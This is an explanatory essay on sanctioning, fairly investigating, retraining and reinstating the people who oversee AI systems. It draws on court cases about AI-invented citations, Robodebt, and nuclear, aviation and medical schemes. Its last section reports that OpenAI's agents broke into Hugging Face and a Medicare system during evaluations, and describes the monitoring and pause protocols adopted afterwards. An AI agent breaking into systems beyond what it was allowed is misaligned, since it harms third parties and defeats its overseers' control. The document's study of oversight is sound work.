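In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, barred lawyers from practising before it for six months. Mike Singh Sethi had signed immigration briefs written by unlicensed law graduates and, by his own account, did not normally check their citations. Two cases cited in the opening brief did not exist. Sethi told the court that these were typographical errors and offered real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support his points. At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible.

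The court fined each lawyer $2,500, ordered them to send the decision to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases, and alerted the state bar. For two years, every filing from their firm must state under penalty of perjury whether anyone used AI and that the signing lawyer has checked that every citation is real. This requirement would adapt well to AI oversight because it targets the duty the lawyers neglected. A reviewer who skipped her checks could similarly be required to record, for some months, what she looked at before each approval.

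In the judges' view, the breach happened when a lawyer signed and filed a brief without reading the cases in it, and they did not punish anyone for using AI. They added that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

The Board of Immigration Appeals then barred Sethi from the immigration courts for the same six months in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), because its rules presume that it will follow a federal court's suspension. Sethi argued that requiring him to verify and disclose would address the risk, and that his clients would suffer. The Board found the hardship claims too vague. For a lawyer who mainly handles immigration cases, the second order may well have been more severe than the first, so anyone choosing a sanction should find out what else it will trigger.

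Other courts reached very different penalties in 2026:

- In March, a divided federal appeals court reprimanded a Pennsylvania lawyer who had neither read his citations nor checked that they existed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case* (2026).
- In May, a federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising in the district after finding that he had misused AI and destroyed the evidence, as Mealey's' *Lawyer Suspended; Court ‘Deeply Troubled’ By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports.
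- In June, a federal judge in Mississippi found invented citations in both sides' briefs. She removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.
- In September, a UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions, as Dino (2026), in *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, reports.
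- In November, a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway, according to Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Licensing bodies' sanctions also vary. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that California's bar court suspended a lawyer for a year and stayed all but 30 days of the suspension. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months after she repeatedly cited wrong or fictitious cases in a murder case.

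The Ohio Supreme Court imposed the most severe of the recent penalties. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on 24 November the court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. When a federal judge ordered her to produce the cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions, and she did not admit using AI until he questioned her. He fined her $7,500, which she agreed to pay at $250 a month, but she had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing five months later.

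The Ohio decision does not show the usual sanction for invented citations, because Wilson had also neglected clients. One couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and her unpaid judgments totaled more than $647,000. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) lists a dishonest or selfish motive, a pattern of misconduct, harm to vulnerable victims and failure to make restitution among the court's aggravating factors. Still, it is one of the few cases here in which a person's own record led to the escalation.

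#### Why lying costs more than the lapse

Dishonesty explains much of the difference between these penalties. The heaviest ones mostly went to people who lied to a court or destroyed evidence, and nuclear workers who tamper with a test face far heavier penalties than those who fail one. Dishonesty can outweigh strong mitigating factors. The Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer 'misled court on AI use'* reports that a Canadian tribunal suspended a lawyer for "repeated instances of dishonesty", although it accepted that she was sincerely sorry, close to retirement and also facing contempt proceedings.

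Some arithmetic shows why the extra penalty for lying has to be large. Let *s* be the penalty for a lapse that an overseer admits, *L* the extra penalty for lying about it, and *q* the chance that the lie comes to light. If a successful lie means no penalty at all, honesty is the cheaper choice only when:

*q* × (*s* + *L*) > *s*, or *L* > *s* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If one lie in four is discovered, the extra penalty for lying has to be more than three times the original penalty to deter it. An employer can also encourage honesty by reducing the original penalty for people who report themselves. If the penalty for an admitted lapse is a conversation with a manager, a moderate penalty for lying will be enough.

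### Robodebt

The lawyers had checked too little of what a machine gave them, while the Australian officials behind Robodebt were responsible for a whole automated scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The scheme used a simple calculation and no AI. The government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Someone who had worked for half the year could appear to have hidden income and receive a demand for a debt that did not exist. A royal commission reported in 2023, and the government then set up an inquiry into whether individual officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

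In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 of the 16 people referred to the inquiry had breached the code, 97 times in all. Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the department that ran the scheme, committed 12 of the breaches. Her successor, Renée Leon, committed 13, and ten other current and former staff committed the remaining 72.

The penalties were light by comparison. Only four of the 12 still worked for the public service, and the inquiry recommended reprimands, fines and demotions for them. One of the four retired before the sanction took effect. SBS reported that there was no framework for punishing former employees. The former officials, including both department heads, have to disclose the finding only if they are asked about it when applying for public service work in the next five years. The Commission said that some of those who had left would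 probably have lost their jobs if they had stayed.

Under the nuclear rule, a worker who resigns to avoid a first sanction gets a longer one. An AI deployer can't discipline someone who has left, but it can finish the investigation, record the sanction it would have imposed and keep the finding in case they reapply.

Several of the breaches concerned other people's working conditions, including setting deadlines without considering staff capacity, telling staff not to consult people who could have checked the advice, and failing to pass on reasonable concerns that the scheme was unlawful. The Commission contrasted senior officials' failures with front-line staff who had raised concerns without success. There is therefore at least one precedent for sanctioning a manager over a workload that led to bad decisions. The manager who told benefits reviewers to read 400 proposals a shift did something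 similar.

The Commission named the two former department heads but none of the others. It argued that publicity could cost people their current jobs even though their conduct would never have justified dismissal. The same worry is reasonable for AI overseers, whose names could come up whenever someone searches for them online. Courts, however, routinely publish lawyers' names, and Judge Manasco made publication part of the sanction. Publication is easier to defend for lawyers, because clients choose them and need to know about sanctions.

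### What goes wrong when an employer counts errors

Leon has more breaches than Campbell, although the inquiry upheld six allegations against Campbell and only four against Leon, because one act can break several parts of the code. Each of Campbell's six allegations counted as two breaches, while two of Leon's counted as four each because they also involved dishonesty and misleading information. The number of breaches depends on how the rules are worded, so it is a poor guide to how severe a penalty should be.

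Counting an overseer's errors has a more serious flaw, because competent reviewers make them too. Suppose a competent reviewer misses 5% of real problems, which is normal for her team, and meets 40 a year. She has about a 13% chance of catching all 40 (0.95⁴⁰), a 27% chance of missing exactly one (40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹), and a 60% chance of missing at least two.

Now suppose that her employer moves her up one step of an ordinary four-step ladder for every miss:

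| Misses in a year | Step she reaches | Chance for an ordinary reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | Spoken warning | 87% |
| At least 2 | Written warning | 60% |
| At least 3 | Suspension | 32% |
| At least 4 | Dismissal | 14% |

A team of 20 such reviewers would lose nearly three a year, all of them doing the job as well as reviewers normally do. If misses never expired, a reviewer would have an 86% chance of being dismissed within three years.

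Counting misses also punishes people for doing more work. A part-time reviewer who misses 15% of problems, three times the normal rate, but meets only ten a year would have a 46% chance of at least two misses, lower than the better reviewer's. Anyone who understood the system would avoid the difficult queue, leaving the office's least experienced reviewers on the cases that matter most.

### Escalating on conduct and on rates

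Sanctions should escalate according to the type of conduct, so that each step responds to a choice the person made. Honest errors never lead to a heavier sanction, however many a reviewer makes. A risky shortcut leads to coaching, and repeating it after coaching leads to a formal warning. Recklessness warrants a heavier first sanction than a risky shortcut does, and falsifying a record may justify removal on the first offense.

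The organisation also has to decide what counts as a repeat. A repeat should mean a lapse that happened after the person received the last warning and had a real chance to act on it. Colin's forty skipped payslips should therefore not count as forty offences and take him from a spoken warning to dismissal in one morning. If an audit later finds that he also skipped payslips on three other mornings that month, before the warning, that shows a habit, which can affect how seriously the office treats his first warning, but it doesn't show that he ignored the warning.

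Suppose the office has since announced that it will enforce the check and has made sure reviewers have time for it. If Colin skips payslips after the announcement, he gets a written warning that lasts six months. If he skips them again in that period, he gets a final warning and loses the authority to approve proposals that stop a payment. After a third time, he would lose the role. If he instead invents the net pay figures to make it look as though he opened the payslips, the office can go straight to a final warning or removal, because he has also lied about the check.

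Error rates are still useful for finding people who need help, but they have to come from tests with planted problems, because the office never learns how many real problems everyone missed. Suppose ordinary reviewers miss 5% of planted problems, and the office looks more closely at anyone who misses seven or more out of 40. An ordinary reviewer has only about a 0.3% chance of missing that many. But a reviewer with a true miss rate of 15% has only a 39% chance, so the office would overlook most of the reviewers it was trying to find. With 120 planted problems and a threshold of 14 misses, the ordinary reviewer's chance of reaching the threshold is still about 0.3%, while the weaker reviewer's rises to 88%. These figures assume that misses are independent and that everyone gets problems of similar difficulty.

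A high miss rate is a reason to look for the cause, which might be poor training, a bad screen, failing eyesight or a run of night shifts. If the reviewer follows the procedure and still misses far more than her colleagues after support, she may be in the wrong job, and the employer may have to move her. That is a judgment about ability, which British employment law treats separately from misconduct, and it shouldn't leave a disciplinary record.

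### A fair process

Even when the scale of sanctions is well designed, an overseer needs a chance to show that her employer has placed her at the wrong level. The sanctions cases provide some models for how to provide one.

An overseer needs notice of what she is accused of, which rule it would break and what penalty she could face. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the judge listed the legal grounds for a sanction and ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. She gave them from Friday lunchtime until Monday afternoon, which was harsh, but she let them and the firm file more after the hearing. An overseer whose job is at stake should have at least a week to respond.

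The overseer also needs the evidence, including the logs, the saved screens, the system's known error rate and her team's results on seeded tests. Without the error rate and test results, she can't show that her miss was ordinary. Some logs will contain trade secrets or personal data, and the employer can let her and her representative read those on its premises.

An accused overseer has to be able to respond before the decision, and she should be able to respond to someone who can change the outcome. In the Robodebt inquiry, people could respond at each stage and ask for more time, which is partly why the inquiry took more than a year. Such delay may harm the overseer too. Paid reassignment in the meantime protects the public without punishing her early.

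The decision-maker should have had no part in the incident. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* describes how independent reviewers decided whether officials had breached the code, and different advisers from outside the officials' agencies then recommended sanctions. Separating the two roles helps because someone who has spent months proving a breach may want a penalty to match the effort. The courts that punished lawyers did not separate them. The Ninth Circuit judges whom Sethi and Rounds had misled also decided how to respond. But judges have training and public scrutiny to keep them honest, which a line manager who set the overseer's quota does not.

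The reasons for a sanction should be given in writing. They should state the rule, the facts and the class of conduct, and explain why a lower step would not be enough. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say they received no written explanation.

Finally, she needs to be able to appeal to someone more senior or from outside who has not dealt with the case. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, says US nuclear plants must have a procedure for reviewing disputed violations. The person hearing the appeal should not be able to increase the penalty, or people with good grounds may be afraid to appeal.

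### The legal minimum in the United States and Great Britain

Most of this is optional for a private employer in the United States. Under employment at will, which applies in every state except Montana, a company can dismiss someone without notice, reasons or a hearing. It cannot dismiss them for an illegal motive, such as race discrimination or retaliation against a protected whistleblower, and a contract or union agreement may give them more protection. So an American AI company could lawfully dismiss an overseer for one honest mistake.

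Public employees have more protection. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that before dismissing a government employee who has a legal right to continued employment, the employer must give notice of the charges, explain the evidence and let the employee respond. Federal law sets more detailed procedures for most established federal staff who face removal, demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days.

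The law in Great Britain falls between the two. Employees with enough service can claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal decides whether the employer had a fair reason and acted reasonably. The qualifying period drops from two years to six months from January 2027 under the Employment Rights Act 2025. A tribunal can increase compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored the Acas code, though breaking the code isn't unlawful in itself.

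| | Private employee, US | Federal employee facing removal, US | Employee, Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None required | 30 days in writing, with specific reasons | Written notice of the allegation and possible consequences |
| Evidence | None required | Right to review the material the agency relies on | Normally copies of written evidence |
| Chance to answer | None required | At least seven days, with a lawyer or other representative | A meeting, with a colleague or union representative |
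| Separate decision-maker | None required | No general bar on a manager who already knows the case | Different people investigate and decide, where practicable |
| Reasons | None required in most states | Written decision with specific reasons | Written outcome |
| Appeal | None required | Merit Systems Protection Board | Internal appeal, then an employment tribunal if eligible |

The British column mostly describes the Acas code, so an employer with good reason can depart from it if they accept the risk. In all three systems, a warning or a loss of oversight duties is harder to challenge than a dismissal. Overseers are more likely to receive these smaller sanctions, and the only process they can count on is what their employer has written down.

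## Retraining and reinstatement

An overseer who has been taken off the approval queue, as a sanction or a precaution, will usually want to return. Somebody then has to decide what she must show before returning and who will check her work afterwards. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine already have procedures for this.

### Correction and punishment

A remedial measure, unlike a penalty of fixed length, ends when the person can do the job again. Suppose a benefits office takes Colin off payment decisions until he shows that he opens claimants' payslips. If he shows this by Thursday, he returns on Thursday, whereas a two-week suspension would keep him away for the full two weeks.

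Removing a reviewer for safety also requires less evidence than suspending her as a punishment. The office can take her off the queue today because it isn't sure it's safe to leave her there, without finding that she did anything wrong. Before punishing her, it must make that finding and should give her a chance to contest it.

A manager who is unsure which of these she is imposing can ask whether she would require the same of someone blameless. US air traffic controllers, for example, have to requalify if they haven't worked a position recently enough. Under the FAA's *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024), a controller coming back from surgery has to show that she can handle a normal workload while someone monitors her directly. Nobody thinks of this as punishment, and a controller who lost her certification for poor performance has to show the same thing.

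If a reviewer loses overtime pay because of a removal described as precautionary, and a note about it goes to her next manager, she will reasonably treat the removal as a penalty. Her colleagues will then be less willing to admit that they find the new screen confusing or can't concentrate after lunch.

There is some evidence of this effect in medicine. Dyrbye, West and colleagues (2017) surveyed 5,829 American doctors for *Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions*. About 40% said they would hesitate to get formal treatment for a mental health condition because of what it might do to their licence. Reluctance was somewhat more common in states whose licence forms asked broader questions about past illness. The survey recorded what doctors said they would do, and illness differs from a skill gap, but an overseer who needs more practice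 has a similar reason to hide it.

The FAA limits what facilities may record about air traffic controllers' training. A certified controller can ask her supervisor for practice on a task she finds difficult, and the facility may not document that practice. Even when a controller loses her certification after an incident, the record of her remedial training must not mention the incident.

Employers can wrongly call a penalty "retraining". If a supervisor spends six weeks on reduced pay in a course he could have finished in a day, he has been suspended without the hearing that should come first.

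### How four schemes return people to duty

#### Nuclear plant operators

US reactor operators must keep requalifying, with an operating test every year and a written examination in every training cycle of up to two years, according to *Licenses* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the federal rules. In 1994 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped requiring operators to pass a requalification test that it ran itself, according to its *Summary Of Licensed Operator Requalification Inspection Program Findings* (1995). The plants now do most of the testing, and the NRC's examination standards apply only when it runs a test itself.

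An operator who fails goes through these steps:

1. The plant takes her off licensed duties. For plants under the newer Part 53, this is compulsory until she has finished any necessary training and passed a retake, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. The older rule only says that the NRC "may" require more training, and proof of it, before she returns.
2. The plant retrains her in the areas where she was weak, and keeps her answers and a record of the extra training until she renews her licence.
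3. She takes a new test of the kind she failed. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), a manual for inspectors, sets a minimum of 30 questions for a written retake and two scenarios for a simulator retake. No item may exactly repeat the original test, and each simulator event must change enough that the right response is different.
4. She returns to work. If she has worked too few shifts that quarter to keep her licence active (normally seven of eight hours or five of twelve), she first has to complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, and the plant certifies that she is qualified.

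The rules set no time limit for retraining or reinstatement. They also don't include a figure for how many retrained operators fail again, but the NRC does collect failure rates. If more than 20% of a plant's operators fail, inspectors record a deficiency, and a rate of 50% or more can lead to an inspection of the training programme.

#### Air traffic controllers

When an air traffic controller loses her certification for poor performance, her operations supervisor uses a standard list of job tasks to record the specific deficiency. The supervisor then chooses training to fit it, such as classroom work, simulator practice or supervised work with real traffic. The supervised hours cannot exceed the facility's maximum for a complete beginner. She then has to pass a skill check at normal workload. If she fails, her union contract determines what happens next. The recertification rules don't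 require extra supervision after she passes, and they include no success rate for retraining.

For controllers who are still certified, the FAA's *Individual Performance Management (IPM) for Operational Personnel* (2012) tells supervisors to base training on ongoing assessment, not a single event. This protects a competent controller from being sent to training only because one ordinary slip had a frightening result.

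The FAA also treats time away as a problem in itself. A controller who lost currency less than 30 days ago can recertify without training if her supervisor agrees. Between 30 and 120 days, she needs up to half the supervised hours required of a beginner. After 120 days, she needs up to the full number, plus classroom and simulator work. An AI deployer that keeps an overseer off the job during a six-month investigation should expect her to need refresher training even if the investigation clears her.

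#### Pilots in the FAA Compliance Program

Since 2015 the FAA has tried to resolve honest mistakes by pilots without legal action. Its current framework is the *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022). The detailed steps for remedial training come from *Remedial Training Guidance and Procedures for Flight Standards Service* (2015), a notice that expired in 2016. Its contents were due to move into a permanent order, so some details may have changed.

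Under the notice, the inspector investigating the mistake decides whether to offer training. The mistake must have been unintentional, the pilot must show a constructive attitude, and she can't have been flying for an airline. A different FAA official then meets her and agrees on a syllabus with her. This official may not discuss the merits of the case or take part in any enforcement, so the pilot can talk openly about what she finds difficult. She pays for the training, and normally has 21 days to finish it and provide her instructor's signature. She keeps her certificate throughout, so she doesn't need reinstatement.

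If a pilot doesn't finish her retraining, the FAA resumes legal action, and she has to agree beforehand not to argue that the case has become too old. If she needs much longer than 21 days, the FAA may re-examine her, because the delay suggests she was never properly qualified. A pilot who wanders onto an active runway gets a standard course the first time. If she does it again, the inspector has to decide whether repeating the course would help or legal action makes more sense.

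Some cases are unsuitable for training. AOPA's *FAA's Compliance Program* (2019) lists intentional or reckless conduct, crimes, repeated noncompliance and lack of qualification among the matters that FAA staff must or may send to enforcement. Aviation Week's *Will The FAA Reverse Its Compliance Philosophy?* notes that the Compliance Program order is guidance without the force of law. A pilot cannot appeal a refusal to offer training.

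It is unclear how well the programme works. In 2020 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FAA officials believed the programme was meeting its safety goals, based on examples. The GAO found that the FAA could not know whether the programme improved safety without evaluating it.

#### Doctors with alcohol or drug problems

Most US states have a physician health programme for doctors whose drinking or drug use could endanger patients. Specialists assess the doctor, who signs a monitoring agreement that usually lasts about five years. After treatment, the programme supports her return to practice and typically monitors her through random urine tests and reports from someone at her workplace. If she breaks the agreement, the programme can report her to the state medical board, which can revoke her licence.

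*Five Year Outcomes in a Cohort Study of Physicians Treated for Substance Use Disorders in the United States* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) reports this scheme's results for 802 doctors from 16 state programmes. About 19% failed the programme, mostly early in treatment. Of the 647 who finished treatment and went back to work under monitoring, 126 (19%) tested positive in the next five years, and 33 of those tested positive again. After five years, 79% of the 802 had a licence and were working.

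There was no comparison group, and doctors have an unusual amount to lose, so the figures may not carry over to other jobs, but they do suggest that one relapse need not end a career. They also suggest that monitoring should continue after someone returns, since a relapse could come years later. In 2014 North Carolina's state auditor found that doctors had no independent way to dispute evaluations by the state's programme, although the audit found no actual abuse.

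| | Who decides | What the person must show | How long it takes | Supervision afterwards | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | The plant, with NRC inspectors checking | A pass on a new test of the kind she failed | No fixed limit | 40 hours if her licence has become inactive | None in the rules |
| Air traffic controllers | The operations supervisor | Normal workload under direct monitoring | Up to a beginner's supervised hours, plus any other training | None prescribed | None in the order |
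| Pilots | An FAA inspector, then a separate training official | Completed training, with an instructor's signature | Normally 21 days | None prescribed | No evaluation as of 2020 |
| Doctors | The programme, and the medical board if the licence is at stake | Completed treatment and continued abstinence | Monitoring for about five years | Random tests and workplace reports | 19% of those who returned tested positive within five years |

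### How many catches are enough?

Before a person who supervises AI systems returns to the role, the office can test her with planted problems. It has to decide how many she must catch to be reinstated.

Suppose her true miss rate is *m*, and that missing one problem doesn't make her more likely to miss the next. Her chance of catching all of *n* planted problems is then (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If the office wants to be 95% confident that her miss rate is below 10%, it needs a test that someone with a 10% miss rate would pass less than 5% of the time:

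0.90ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.90 = 28.4

She therefore needs 29 catches in a row. A reviewer who misses 10% would pass a test of 28 catches 5.2% of the time, and a test of 29 catches 4.7% of the time. To show a miss rate below 5%, she would need 59 catches in a row (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4).

This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that she is good, because that chance also depends on how many of the test takers are weak reviewers, which the office may not know.

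A perfect score is a harsh standard. If the team's normal miss rate is 5%, an ordinary reviewer has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so the office would be turning away most people who were as good as their colleagues. A longer test can allow a few misses and still be just as hard for a weak reviewer to pass:

| Planted problems | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if she misses 10% | Chance if she misses 5% | Chance if she misses 2% |
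|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |
| 154 | 9 | 4.9% | 76% | Over 99% |

If one proposal in 50 is planted and a reviewer handles 180 proposals a shift, a test with 29 planted proposals takes about eight shifts, one with 61 takes about 17 and one with 154 takes about 43. She can keep working on the queue during the test if a colleague checks her work. The office could start with 29 planted proposals and extend the test to 61 if she misses one or two. It could ask a statistician to adjust the thresholds, since each extra look at the results gives a weak reviewer another chance to pass.

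Retakes also make it easier to pass by luck. Someone who misses 10% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-catch test once, but a 13.5% chance of passing at least one of three attempts. The office should therefore require more training between attempts. According to CustomsMobile's *Re-applications*, applicants for a first nuclear operator's licence must wait two months to reapply after failing once, and six months after failing a second time.

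The planted problems also have to include enough of the kind of error she made before. If only six of the 29 are misread payslips, catching all six shows only that her miss rate for payslips is probably below 39%. If her earlier mistakes were with payslips, the office needs to plant 29 misread payslips and can plant fewer errors of other kinds.

Finally, the test has to count wrong rejections, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted problem while delaying hundreds of families' payments. The office can compare her rejections of sound proposals with the rest of the team's.

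If trained reviewers missed most of the planted errors when the office first tried out the task, hardly anyone will pass, so the office has to change the task before it tests anyone for reinstatement.

### When she knows a test is coming

People concentrate harder when they expect a test, so an announced test mostly measures the best a supervisor can do. It is still useful, because someone who fails while trying her hardest needs more training. To learn how she performs in routine work, the office also needs to plant test cases that she can't predict.

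The problems used to test a supervisor before reinstatement should be rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for target objects in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. An office that packs many problems into one morning's test will therefore overestimate how well the supervisor catches rare ones.

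It is fairer, and no less effective, to tell all staff that the office plants problems and what happens when someone misses one, while keeping the timing secret. Every reviewer should get planted problems at the same rate. If only reviewers returning from retraining get them, they will know that any strange proposal is probably a test, and being tested will become a mark of disgrace.

Testing reviewers with secretly planted cases has its own risks. Plants made from altered past cases are harder to recognise than invented ones, but reviewers will tell each other about them, so the office needs new ones regularly. The system must also block any planted proposal that a reviewer approves, so that the test never stops a real family's payment. A reviewer who has seen many plants may assume that a real emergency is another one. Reviewers should therefore treat every case as real, and a named person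 outside the team should be able to confirm a plant only after the reviewer has responded.

### When the system has changed

A pass shows that she can catch the errors in the test. If the developer updates the system a month later, it may stop misreading payslips and start applying last year's benefit rates, and her 29 catches will be very little evidence that she can catch the new errors.

Nuclear regulators require plants to keep every licensed operator informed of design and procedure changes as part of their training, and the FAA requires air traffic controllers to train on new equipment before they use it. Similarly, after each major update, a deployer can audit a sample of the new version's output to find what it now gets wrong, then give the whole team practice on those errors. Someone returning from a long absence needs that practice too, but it shouldn't go on her record as remedial,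 since her colleagues had to learn the same thing.

A change to the system can also make a return test out of date. An overseer who passed in March but waited until June for a place on the rota should take a short new test if the system has changed in between. Her March result shows only that she was good at catching the errors the system made then, and the office may still have to identify the new ones.

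### When real problems are too rare to measure

An overseer who monitors AI agents for break-ins might see a real one once a year, or never. If one run in 10,000 has a real problem, she would have to watch about 290,000 runs to see 29 problems. Her record of real catches is therefore almost no evidence for or against her.

Few nuclear operators will ever see a serious leak of cooling water, but they have to practise for one every year, on a simulator if not at the plant. The simulator has to reproduce how the plant behaves, with similar controls and instruments. For some exercises, an operator can stand at the real control panel and talk through what she would do without touching the controls. An AI deployer could replay the logs of past incidents through its monitoring screens and have the overseer walk through the steps for stopping a run, including the phone call she would make at night.

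Simulated incidents can only resemble the ones somebody has thought of, though. Nobody at OpenAI could have replayed the Hugging Face break-in in June. So the office should also test what matters in any incident, such as whether she escalates when she doesn't understand something and whether she can find the stop button in ten seconds.

### Conditions of return

**Full return** suits an overseer who passed the test and made an honest error, or who was taken off the queue only as a precaution. She should get all her authority back on the same day, because quietly keeping her away from difficult cases after clearing her is still a punishment.

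**Lower-risk work** suits someone whose problem affects only part of the job. Colin, for example, could go back to renewals first. But renewals may teach him nothing about the harder cases, so the office should set a date to test him on those. Otherwise the temporary restriction will become permanent because nobody remembers to lift it.

Supervised return means someone checks her work until she has shown she can do it alone. The checker should decide each case before seeing her answer, because otherwise he may just agree with it. In the benefits office, checking all 80 proposals a day that change or stop a payment would take most of a colleague's shift. Checking only the 20 that stop a payment takes three hours and twenty minutes, and after two good weeks the colleague could check only five a day.

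Permanent removal is right when an overseer still can't do the job after suitable training, or when the office can't trust her to be honest. Seeded tests are the wrong way to judge honesty because they measure whether a reviewer can spot errors. The reviewer who forged her colleague's initials could catch twenty-nine seeded errors and still be dishonest. Before reinstating her, the office should consider whether she admitted everything or only what it could prove. If it takes her back, it should start her on work whose records someone else can verify. Someone removed for lack of ability should be able to apply again if the job changes.

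Whatever the office decides, it should put the conditions in writing and have her sign them. They should state which work she may do, who checks it, what result ends the conditions, and when someone will review them if she hasn't reached it. They should also say what happens if she misses a problem during the supervised period. One miss among 50 plants is normal for a good reviewer and shouldn't send her back to the beginning, but skipping a check she has just agreed to do is a new lapse. The trainer who helps her prepare should not be the person who investigated her, for the same reason the FAA separates those roles.

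### When retraining is the wrong answer

Retraining can only fix a lack of knowledge or skill. It is tempting in other cases too, because it is cheap, looks like action and doesn't require the manager to change anything. A course on reading payslips would not have helped Ruth, because she couldn't open them. If the office removes her for retraining and leaves the database closed, another reviewer will make the same mistake.

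The office can find out whether skill was the problem by running the seeded test twice, once when she is rested and has plenty of time, and once under normal conditions. It should also give both tests to some of her colleagues.

- If she fails both and her colleagues pass both, she needs training.
- If she catches 29 out of 29 in a quiet room but misses eight out of 29 at the end of a shift, and her colleagues do much the same, she already has the skill. The office should cut the quota or shorten the shift.
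- If everyone fails even in the quiet room, either the screen hides the problem or the original training was bad.
- If only she gets worse at the end of a shift, the cause may be her health, a second job or a run of nights, and somebody should ask her about it.

When NRC inspectors review operators' errors at nuclear plants, they include at least one case in which the plant decided not to give more training, and check whether that decision fitted the problem. If an error recurs after training, they ask whether the plant's original diagnosis was right.

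Even when training would help, other fixes are often stronger. *RCA²: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a 2015 guide from the US National Patient Safety Foundation, classes training as one of the weaker responses to a medical error, along with warnings and new policies. It ranks changes that make the error difficult or impossible higher. This ranking rests mostly on expert judgment, but it fits evidence that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Requiring reviewers to enter the net pay first, as the model duty statement does, would work even when they are tired or have forgotten their training.

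## A scheme for staff who supervise AI agents

An organisation that has settled its duties, sanctions and return tests still has to combine them into one scheme, so that overseers know before their first shift what will happen if they make a mistake. AI companies offer few examples to copy. When their staff have made errors in supervising AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves), the companies have mostly announced new procedures and said nothing about individuals.

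### How AI companies have responded to staff errors

OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff "determined" that it could continue, while OpenAI uses the word "advised". People are more accountable for a decision they make than for one they advise on. OpenAI's technical report mentions no discipline.

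OpenAI did change what it expects of the next person on call:

- Its monitors of models' reasoning and actions should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning.
- The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
- If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
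- OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.
- A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who decides on pausing, notifying victims and restarting.

A responder now needs proof to let a run continue, whereas in June she needed a reason to stop it. The change protects a cautious responder and makes her conduct easier to judge. But "conclusively" sets a demanding standard, because if a run she let continue turns out badly, her proof will look inconclusive in hindsight. OpenAI could reduce this problem by listing what counts as proof for the most common false alarms.

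OpenAI was slower to deal with the Medicare breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the dates, taken from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 29 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had promised in its report of 26 August to clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties, but Services Australia did not yet know about the breach.

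Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said people had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties before it fully understood an incident. The company had also set up an alarm for models that contact the internet in ways they shouldn't during tests, which had let it tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

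Neither KBC nor Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, mentions discipline for anyone over the delay. Discipline would have been hard to justify because, as far as the public record shows, the staff had no internal deadline to miss. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary disclosures. After a separate incident involving a wiki, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by its models, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Now that Kwon has promised prompt notice, someone who waits a month to report a breach would have much less of an excuse.

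The law can also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious incident, or two days if the incident is among the most severe.

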